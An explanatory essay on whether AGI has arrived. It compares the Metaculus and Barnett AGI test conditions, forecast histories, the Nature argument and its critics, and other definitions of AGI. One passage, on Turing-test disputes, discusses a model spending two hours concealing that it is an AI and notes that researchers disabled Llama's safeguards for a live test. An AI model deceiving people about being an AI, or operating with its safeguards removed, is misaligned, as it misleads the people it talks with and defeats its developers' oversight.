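The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it would, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote. Greg Brockman's remark about AGI that "we're there" doesn't qualify as such a statement, because he didn't say that Astra met these conditions. The official date would be the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, so a committee could decide years later that the date had already passed.

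### The weakly general question

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) set an easier test in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single unified system must again meet four conditions, each of which should be easy for a typical college-educated person.

The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. It must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder, but changing "long" to "short" makes "it" mean the van.

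The third condition is a score at or above the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must work only from images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.

Finally, the system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, using the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play, which is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames per second.

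A third test, used in a 2022 forecasting tournament, combines parts of both questions. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it kept Barnett's conversation, knowledge and coding conditions but replaced the car task with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It needs no robot, so it is closer than Barnett's test to the conversation-and-coding definition. The median forecast for when it would be passed was 2060 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier tournaments, and 2046 among experts.

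### Which conditions have AI systems met?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, wrote on X that the Atari game was the only test in the weakly general question that AI had yet to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT.

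This tally is generous because GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test judged by students and paid volunteers, whereas Metaculus's administrators interpret the Loebner condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. They interpret it this way partly because past contestants had to answer Winograd questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls this condition the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

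GPT-3 is a doubtful choice for the Winograd test, which requires a score of 90%. OpenAI reported that it scored about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set that the question gives as an example. GPT-4 also fell short, at 87.5%. Newer models have very probably passed 90%, since they are much better at harder reasoning tasks.

GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the SAT, above the 75th. But OpenAI hasn't published a list of GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included fewer than ten SAT exams.

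The Atari condition still seems to be open, since no published demonstration by early December 2026 appears to show a general-purpose model exploring all 24 rooms within the time limit. Finishing the first level would not be enough, because a player can do that after visiting only 15 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). The player has to collect three of the four keys and save two of them until the third-to-last room, so the game rewards planning far ahead. A program trained only on Atari games might explore every room, but it would still have to hold a conversation and take the SAT to satisfy the question.

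GPT-6 Astra may be able to learn Montezuma's Revenge. On ARC-AGI-3, which also involves exploring unfamiliar environments, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to the AGI Society. But Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps, and a large model may take longer to choose a move than the game allows. The condition refers to the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which may permit pausing the game while the model chooses a move.

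The table shows where both questions stand in early December 2026:

| Condition | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly general question** | | |
| Loebner-type Turing test | Disputed | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed shorter tests with ordinary judges |
| Winograd sentences, 90% | Very probably met | GPT-4 came close in 2023, and newer models are much stronger |
| SAT mathematics | Score met, training limit unverified | GPT-4, around the 90th percentile |
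| Montezuma's Revenge | Not demonstrated | Astra's results in other unfamiliar environments |
| **Barnett's question** | | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Untested | GPT-5 passed a 15-minute text test |
| Model car | Not demonstrated | Language models have controlled robots in experiments |
| MMLU | Average met, minimum unconfirmed | OpenAI's o1 averaged about 92% in 2024 |
| APPS interview problems, 90% | Untested on leading models | Gemini 4 Argon and Astra solved harder olympiad problems |
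| **Both questions** | | |
| One unified system | Not demonstrated | The results come from different models |

Assembling the car is the biggest gap in Barnett's list. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, through options ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. This research bears on whether a language model can act in the physical world, but assembling a detailed kit also requires finding small parts, handling them without damage and noticing when one is in the wrong place.

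Coding is probably the easiest of Barnett's conditions for the leading models, but even a perfect programmer might miss the 90% mark on APPS. If the tests for more than a tenth of the problems reject correct programs, as they did in CodeContests, a solver that doesn't game the tests can't reach 90%. Failures therefore need to be checked by hand before they count as evidence that a model can't code.

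### How the forecasts have moved

In July 2026, Metaculus gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for the weakly general question and 8 November 2030 for Barnett's. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the former, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the latter. Both medians had moved back and forth over the previous years:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general question | Barnett's question |
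|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | Not available | 4 April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026, before July | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | Not available | 15 April 2030 |

The latest median date on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is within two weeks of the early 2025 median. In between, forecasters moved the date about three years later and then brought it forward again.

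In March 2026, Mollick and Stefan Schubert pointed out that forecasters on the weakly general question expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). In Hadshar's figures, the median forecast was 2028 in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Metaculus still showed June 2028 in mid-2026, although models had improved greatly.

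One explanation is that forecasters began to take the questions' detailed conditions more seriously. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Someone could make that bet without doubting that models can reason or converse. Other forecasters may ignore the conditions and answer according to their own idea of AGI, which makes the medians hard to interpret.

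In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a machine to pass Barnett's conversation-only test in May 2029, about four years before they expected a system to meet all four conditions. The car condition is the most likely reason for the gap, since models were already good at answering questions and writing code. But about ten times as many people answered the question with four conditions, so some of the gap may come from differences in who answered.

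### Disputes over resolution

Mollick's tally used a different model for each condition. The question requires one system to meet them all, so the tally shows at most that all but one of the conditions can be met separately. A newer model will usually keep its predecessors' skill at mathematics, but it won't necessarily be as good at passing for a person. The AGI Society could list only "prior GPT evidence" for Astra in Turing's game.

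It is less clear what "unified" should exclude. A developer could train one language model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. That model would arguably satisfy the wording, since a single network would do every task and might be able to explain its moves. Critics reply that such training might make the model worse at other tasks. If so, the rule would exclude a collection of narrow programs but admit a single network trained just for the test.

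A similar problem arises if an agent writes and trains a separate program to play the game. A person who did this would show considerable ability, but would not personally have learned to play. The published wording doesn't settle whether the agent and its program count as one system.

Another dispute is over whether refusing requests reveals that a model isn't human. Some commenters argue that any mainstream model, however intelligent, would give itself away if a judge asked how to make a chemical weapon, because it would reply with a stiff lecture about its principles. But a person might refuse too, since most people don't know how to make such a weapon and many wouldn't help if they did. The style of the refusal gives the model away, and a persona prompt or further training could change that style. For example, the model could say it has no idea and ask why the judge wants to know, which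 would protect the public just as well.

Developers may still be unwilling to release a model that will spend two hours hiding that it is an AI. Researchers could modify a model with downloadable weights themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did when they disabled Llama's safeguards for their live test. However, the best such models are some months behind the leading ones, and the same modified model would also have to meet every other condition.

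Perhaps nobody will bother to run the tests. The Loebner Prize ended after 2019, and its last contest had no judges. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". A commenter under *Is weakly general AI already possible?* suggested that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when somebody would find it worthwhile.

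Even a revived Loebner contest would need clearer rules. A machine that people could not tell from a human would fool each judge half the time. With four judges, it would fool fewer than two and miss the medal in 5 of 16 contests on average, so one contest could not show that a system passes "reliably".

Barnett's alternative routes reduce this problem because a developer or committee can use existing evidence without repeating every test, but they also bring back the disagreement that a formal test was supposed to avoid. For example, a committee could accept olympiad results in place of an APPS score, but it would have much less evidence of how a system would perform in a two-hour conversation if nobody had held one.

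### How far did the authors trust conversation and coding?

Their lists of conditions suggest that neither author thought conversation and coding were sufficient. Anthony did not include coding, even though his question was about a weak form of general AI. He wrote it in January 2020, before language models could write useful programs, and chose a video game to test whether a system could learn something new.

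Barnett's list includes both conversation and coding, but its separate exams cover abilities that a good judge could also test in conversation. In two hours, a judge could ask about law or chemistry and request a short program. The exams make sense if judges might ask too few of these questions, or if a machine might hide its knowledge to seem human. They also set a higher standard than passing as a person, since hardly anyone could score 90% across 57 subjects.

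Assembling the car tests physical ability, which a typed conversation cannot measure, because a system might describe every step correctly and still be unable to fit a wheel. Barnett evidently thought that general AI should be able to act in the physical world, so a system that can only talk and code would fail the test.

Some people think even Barnett's conditions are too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the system that eventually meets them will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop truly new capabilities for itself might still qualify. Traders give a 76% chance that the conditions are too weak, though the market is tiny and depends on one person's judgement.

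## Why do some researchers say AGI is already here?

In February 2026 the journal Nature published an argument that AGI has arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, held that language models already do the things that lead us to regard other people as generally intelligent, and that it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. The four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is a different person from Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests at UC San Diego.)

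### The argument in Nature

The article starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The definition requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. A pocket calculator has depth without breadth. The authors admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without one, and that people are the clearest case.

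In steps, the argument runs:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. No person can do everything or is always right, so general intelligence requires neither universal mastery nor perfection.
3. We infer general intelligence in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. We should judge machines by the same standard.
5. Language models now give at least as much evidence of general intelligence as we ask of a person.
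6. Therefore, language models have general intelligence.

Eddy Keming Chen, the article's lead author, said in an account of it by UC San Diego's Erika Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." Few people will deny that humans have general intelligence, but the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considered this the most important step. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, which can do whatever any other computer can, but Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. A definition that requires only ability comparable to a human's avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to be universal in that sense.

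Nobody can do everything, so we can excuse a model for failing at tasks that most people can't do, but not at tasks that nearly every adult can. We don't hold it against a novelist that she can't do organic chemistry, because most other people can't either. We would be more worried if she couldn't follow a short list of instructions.

Such failures are likely, because a model's strengths and weaknesses don't match a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and argue against ranking all intelligence on a single scale. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the question in the Nature article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

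A commenter under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that the authors set the bar low when it suits them. Models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, so we should expect them to do at least as well as a person with the same resources. The commenter said the argument was like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The comparison works because a cannonball can't turn or land. If a model can do the equivalent, its greater resources don't matter.

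### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues don't rely on one decisive test. They use three levels of evidence, which Johnson summarises:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

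These researchers concluded that the leading models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They did not require a model to make a revolutionary breakthrough, because hardly any people have made one and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence.

Ordinary conversation therefore counts as the most basic kind of evidence. Entry-level coding falls between the Turing-test and expert levels, since it takes more than basic literacy but much less than an olympiad medal. A system could meet the conversation-and-coding definition and still be well short of the expert level, which requires strong results in several fields. Perfect scores on olympiad problems show that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have reached that level in programming, but their other abilities need separate evidence.

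### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 adds

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by treating each whole number *x* as if it had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than √*n*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, while √*n* is a million.

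The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

This result undercuts an earlier reply to the Nature article. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus said that AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős did not change their view. They argued that the models had mostly searched and recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is well known. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI researcher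 Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the challenge that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in about 2035.

Critics can still say that the proof recombines existing ideas. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work. If recombining ideas can settle the most famous problem in mathematics, the fact that a system recombines them no longer shows that it will fail on new problems.

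It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at one of Claude's suggestions, which was to repeat an operation called a theta lift about √*X* times when studying a sum of length *X*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another.

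Torres also cites a Quanta Magazine report in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are thus better evidence that a model can work alone, though the Riemann proof is better evidence of depth. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that, on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

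These results go beyond what Chen and colleagues required, but only in mathematics. Yudkowsky expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Code can be tested by running it, but much of what people do can't be definitely tested, such as comforting a friend or deciding which product a company should build. The mathematics is therefore strong further evidence that AI can do difficult testable work, as coding already suggested, but it adds much less evidence that AI can do other kinds of work.

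### Should we judge machines by the same standard?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, argued that intelligent speech is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. In a grocery store, a quick look is usually enough to tell whether something grew on a plant, but it would no longer be enough if he knew that many people had been working hard on convincing artificial fruit. Similarly, when a person speaks intelligently, our evidence includes knowing that a human brain is at work. When a language model produces the same words, we know that a large team of engineers built it.

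This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine, especially in conversation, since developers train models on human writing. But further tests can eventually satisfy us. Someone who suspects a fruit is artificial can cut it open, taste it and plant the seeds. Similarly, we can give a model unfamiliar problems and study its inner workings. Maudlin went further and denied that output alone could ever be enough, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output. But Chen and colleagues claim only that good answers are *evidence* of intelligence.

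In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that we don't fully understand how human minds work, but we do know that language models work by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. Vannacci held that token prediction is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing any intelligence. On this view, evidence of AGI would have to be behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain.

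That condition is too strong. A machine's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, so a machine could meet the condition only if its builders didn't understand it. A complete science of the brain would likewise explain everything people do, but it wouldn't show that people aren't intelligent. "It predicts tokens" also explains very little about a correct proof, because a model that gets the proof wrong predicts tokens too. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

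Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects any inference from behaviour to intelligence. Following Searle, he holds that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. He compares AI to stage magic, which could not become real magic however good the show. He also finds the article's definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks may just mean tasks that require intelligence.

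Listing the tasks, such as proving theorems or planning a journey, easily removes the circularity. The comparison with magic is weaker than it looks, because a magician only seems to saw an assistant in half, while a program that seems to sort a list has sorted it, and a proof that passes every check is a proof. Feser can still deny that the machine understands any of it, but the machine would still be able to do the tasks.

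### Is it only pattern-matching?

People who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding, and so must fail on truly new problems. The Nature article replies that they don't always fail. Vannacci restates the article's case in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, starting with the models' success on new mathematical problems.

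On Leiter Reports, several commenters made the objection more precise, saying that models can *interpolate*, or fill gaps between known examples, but can't *extrapolate* beyond them. One could easily imagine a model writing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Webern, because its training data includes both. The same commenter saw no reason to expect original proofs, but that prediction proved wrong in less than a year.

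Another commenter replied that it is hard even to say what counts as extrapolation when the data have many features. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a system has seen ten examples, each with one random number attached. The number on an eleventh example will fall between the smallest and the largest of the ten with a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. If each example has 100 independent numbers, the chance that the new one is within the known range on all of them is

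$$\left(\frac{9}{11}\right)^{100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about two in a billion. More examples widen the ranges, but the number needed to surround most new cases on all sides grows exponentially with the number of features. By this measure, almost everything a language model does with a new request is extrapolation. The useful question is then how far from its training a model can go before it fails, and in which subjects.

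### The world, the body and goals

Critics also say that language models have no model of the world, only of text. Chen and colleagues reply, in a sentence Ali Hasan quotes on Daily Nous, that a system has a model of the world if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. Hasan objects that they haven't dealt with Searle's Chinese room, whose occupant could answer what-if questions without knowing what they were about.

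If we care about ability, it matters more whether the answers are right. A commenter on Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked several models to draw a possum with some body parts labelled. The possums were good, but the labels pointed more or less at random, so "ear" might point to a foot. A computer vision specialist replied that this was probably an engineering problem, because developers had largely added vision to language models as an afterthought. The specialist expected models to pass within one to three years. Even so, the drawings show that a model can talk sensibly about ears and feet without being able to point them out.

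Coding tests a world model better than small talk does. To fix a bug, an agent has to predict how changing a line would affect the program, and running the program shows whether the prediction was right. But this is a limited test, because the code determines what happens in a program, while much of what matters in a court may never be written down. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, pointed out that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions that often leave out the judge's real reasons. Someone replied that this showed ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence.

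The article also denies that general intelligence requires a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling their movements. An alien that couldn't control its movements might be intelligent and still fail to meet that definition.

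Will Conner thought these examples missed the point, which is whether a system can get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking could do this, and he had grown up with a healthy body. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a system can acquire it without ever having moved. Coding agents partly meet Conner's concern because they correct their code when a test run fails.

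Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals or act unprompted. They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. Conner objected that this dismisses the issue far too quickly, because forming new goals in an unfamiliar situation is plausibly part of being *generally* intelligent. A commenter on Leiter Reports added that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so if a system can't decide what is worth doing, the general intelligence belongs to its user.

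Choosing a final goal is different from working out the steps towards it. Alpöge set the direction for the Riemann proof, but Claude could hardly have contributed so much without working out intermediate steps itself. An employee who never chooses her own projects can still be highly intelligent if she works out how to complete the ones she is given. Another Leiter Reports commenter suggested that companies may avoid giving models their own goals because they want predictable products. If so, the lack of final goals reflects what developers want to sell more than what the models could do.

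### Confident mistakes

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. The Nature article argues that this is becoming less common and that people also have false memories, biases and illusions. The philosopher Elisa Freschi answered on Daily Nous that the two kinds of mistake have little in common except the name. Another commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her own knowledge is weak, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

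Quattrociocchi and colleagues give experimental support for this from a study that Quattrociocchi co-wrote. People and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

Claude made a similar mistake about its own prospects. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also expected the proof to come years later than it did, so this mistake doesn't rule out general intelligence. But the comparison doesn't show whether models' confidence matches their accuracy as well as people's does, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on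 the models' answers.

### Earlier and less formal versions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the most important parts of AGI had been achieved, though the leading models still made simple arithmetic mistakes. They based their case on breadth. Earlier systems did one task or a fixed set of them, but the new models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, several media and dozens of languages.

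The models could also follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered especially important. In one of their examples, the user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks for some, such as "push" and "pull". They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers far surpass it. The writer Robin Sloan made much the same point in January 2026, arguing that language models differ from single-purpose systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because they are general (quoted in Willison, 2026).

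Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned against treating fluent conversation as proof of AGI, citing a "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after a film character whom everyone takes seriously because he looks the part. They thought people were reluctant to recognise AGI partly out of healthy doubt about the tests, and partly because of rival theories, a wish to keep humans special and worries about the economy. They also rejected the demand that an AGI work in a particular way, arguing that a good enough test should settle the matter, a view that Maudlin and Vannacci dispute.

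Their claim that AGI had arrived was premature in 2023 by the conversation-and-coding definition, because the models were broad but could not yet code competently. They wrote that the models were competent at almost any information task that people can do, describe in words and measure. Fixing a bug from a written report is such a task, but the first models tested on SWE-bench that year failed nearly all of its tasks.

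Coding plays a much larger part in *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, published about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The author wrote that in 2018, he would have expected an AGI to be able to think, plan, achieve goals (including intermediate ones it sets itself) and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He thought the models clearly did the first three. The fourth was debatable because they couldn't, for example, make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed their equipment more than the models.

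He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning an AI just general enough to count as AGI. His main evidence was that, in his own work, he could delegate more coding to the models than he would expect of a junior engineer. His fourth condition is easier to meet than the Nature article's requirement of depth, because a meaningful attempt satisfies it even if the attempt fails.

Several commenters thought the author was generalising from software. One wrote that he mostly used the models in the area they were designed for, and that they were far less competent elsewhere. Another had failed to get a model to extract sections from books and reformat them, and suggested that the author was mistaking the combination of a model and a patient, expert user for an AGI. Others blamed that failure on the choice of model and tools. The author admitted that he often had to fill gaps and that the models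 worked entirely alone only on narrow tasks, but said that assigning work to a junior engineer was not much different. He also gave the models several hundred lines of standing instructions, more than most junior engineers get with a task.

The commenters also disagreed about the word "general". One argued that it has meaning only in contrast to "narrow", so a system is not an AGI if there is even one computer task that a typical person can do and it can't. That standard is clear but harsh, since many people of ordinary intelligence can't do some task that a typical person can. Another commenter used the philosopher Toby Ord's image of friends hiking up a mountain into cloud, who may never agree on when they entered it but still have to decide when to rope themselves together.

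### How much of the case rests on conversation and coding?

If we knew only that a system had passed a 15-minute Turing test and could program at an entry level, the Nature argument would have the lowest of its three levels of evidence, plus some depth in a single field. We wouldn't know whether the system could solve a chemistry problem or plan a journey unless the judge had happened to ask. The claim that models provide as much evidence as we ask of a person would be much weaker, because we usually assume that a person who can converse and program has many other human abilities too. For a machine, that assumption needs support from a wider range of results, including science, languages, practical reasoning and creative work.

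Chen and colleagues' argument depends little on whether a judge in a Turing test mistakes a machine for a human, because they don't require an intelligent system to resemble a person. Conversation still matters because people use it to set tasks and ask follow-up questions.

Leaving out coding would weaken the argument more. Agents that write and debug software provide some of the clearest evidence that models can predict the effects of a change, learn from feedback within a task and set their own intermediate goals. Critics of the article say models lack these abilities.

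## What do other definitions of AGI require that these two tests leave out?

Most people who deny that AGI has arrived use a definition that requires more than conversation and coding. Some definitions require a system to do most kinds of paid work, others to match skilled or educated adults across a wide range of abilities, and others to learn new skills as efficiently as people do.

### Doing most paid work

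In 2005 Nils Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would mean that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". He argued for building general-purpose, "educable" systems rather than writing a special program for each job. Such systems could learn any of thousands of jobs, of which entry-level programming is one.

OpenAI's 2018 charter requires more than these tests, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only equals a human worker, or that needs constant supervision, doesn't qualify. Whether a system qualifies as AGI also matters commercially. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI, which an expert panel has to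 verify.

According to *A Definition of AGI*, the two companies had reportedly treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. The paper rejects profit as a measure because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raised two other problems with economic definitions in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. Some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. The law or public opinion might also prevent a system from doing a job it is capable of. They therefore wanted to define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

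There is little evidence that any system meets OpenAI's definition. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. The best system passed only 24.0% of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 beats Claude Fable 5 on brutal new Agents’ Last Exam benchmark*. That result predates GPT-6, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

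At the start of 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a more direct test, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The judge designs several days of work for a machine or a skilled professional to do on a computer with internet access. The judge might train the participant as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback on the calls it takes. The machine passes if it works as well as the professional.

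One of the best features of Turing's game is that the judge can choose any subject, and Ng's test extends this freedom to work. Developers who know that a test will involve coding can prepare a model for it, but in Ng's test they wouldn't know which job the judge would choose. One trial would still prove little, because a system that could do 60% of remote jobs would probably pass a test on one job picked at random. It would pass five in a row only about 8% of the time.

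### Matching adults across many abilities

Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. The lowest level of general AI, "Emerging", performs as well as or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI, which is closest to most older ideas of AGI, performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The next two levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone.

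The comparison group for each task is people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. For coding, the group would be programmers, and an entry-level programmer is probably below their median. A system that codes at that level could therefore meet the coding half of the conversation-and-coding definition without being Competent at coding.

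*A Definition of AGI* is more specific. Its 33 authors, who include Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, require an AGI to be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
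| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5, which passed the 15-minute Turing test, scored 29 out of 30 on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 out of 70 on everything else. By this definition, a system can pass as human in conversation and still be far from AGI.

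"A Definition of AGI" gives no scores for later models, and 57% is surely out of date for the best ones. For instance, GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from feedback, but newer models are very good at similar puzzles. The paper also chose to weight the abilities equally, and it warns that a high total could hide a serious failure. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia.

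A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all ten areas, which many graduates have not. It would be unfair to deny that a system has general intelligence because it scored 95%, but a zero in an entire area is a stronger reason to deny it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system has to act on its own initiative or only perform well when prompted.

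### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. A high score on a familiar kind of task may show only that developers had enough training data to teach the skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and just as efficiently.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the system must work out from a few coloured grids the rule that changes one into another, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces these puzzles with unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve.

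At first the leading models could do almost nothing. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores that the foundation released on 4 December:

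| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-2, the winning program scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Some of that progress may have come from training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the benchmark's colour code correctly without being given it, so it had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training. This is less of a problem for ARC-AGI-3 because its games differ more from one another, though developers can also train systems on its public games.

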